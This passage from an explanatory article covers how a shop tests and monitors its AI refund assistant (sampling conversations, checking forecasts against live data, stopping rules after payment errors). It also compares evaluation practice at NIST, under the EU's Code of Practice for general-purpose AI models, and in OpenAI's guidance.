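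Clerks should read a random sample of conversations each week as well as the complaints. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, comes from people who choose to give it, and is skewed towards severe problems. Monitoring data can also be noisy, and by the time a problem appears in the data, it has already affected customers.

The shop can also use live results to check its forecasts. With the double payments fixed and everything else unchanged, the late-tool scenarios would succeed 97% of the time instead of 47%, and the simulation would predict about 12 failed conversations a month at full traffic. If there are 150, the simulated customers may have been too easy, or real customers may be asking for different things, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean the assistant has become worse since launch. The mix of requests can also change with the season, since January will bring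 many more gift returns than June.

The shop needs stopping rules as well as release thresholds. After a single confirmed payment to a stranger, it should switch off the assistant's access to the payment tool until the engineers find the cause. It should then add the failure to its saved tests and ask why none of the earlier tests caught it.

### Practice at NIST, in the EU and at OpenAI

Of these three institutions, only the EU ties test results to a decision on release. NIST leaves that decision to others. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA isn't a certification programme, and future versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they can tolerate. In September 2026 NIST published a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations.

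The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The refund shop isn't one of them, but the developer of its model might be. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

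The code's examples of testing methods include question sets, benchmarks, simulations and red teaming. They also include *human uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task, and *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. The examples don't include reviewing samples of finished work for quality, probably because the chapter is about large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies must also do open-ended testing to look for behaviour they didn't expect.

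Much of the rest resembles the shop's procedure. Companies run lighter tests at set trigger points and a full assessment before a model goes on the market. They define measurable levels of risk and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies therefore have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. But they still write their own criteria, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same results. The shop could also usefully copy the requirement to state the foreseeable conditions under which the reasons for release would no longer hold.

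In its May 2026 guidance on what a single evaluation can support, OpenAI recommends different set-ups for different purposes. Evaluators should use the strongest realistic set-up to estimate the most a model can do, the same tasks, scoring and budget to compare systems, and the strongest attack the expected adversary could manage to test safeguards. The set-up can greatly affect the result. When UK AISI raised the budget in a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says evaluators should report such a result as a lower bound when performance is still rising.

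The guidance sets no release thresholds and gives no method for combining results. It also does not settle how to test what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. OpenAI has an interest in these rules because evaluators will apply them to its models. It also asks evaluators measuring those models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in its own harness, Codex. But its advice to state the claim, the exact system, the budget and the validity checks would make any developer's results, including OpenAI's, easier to question.
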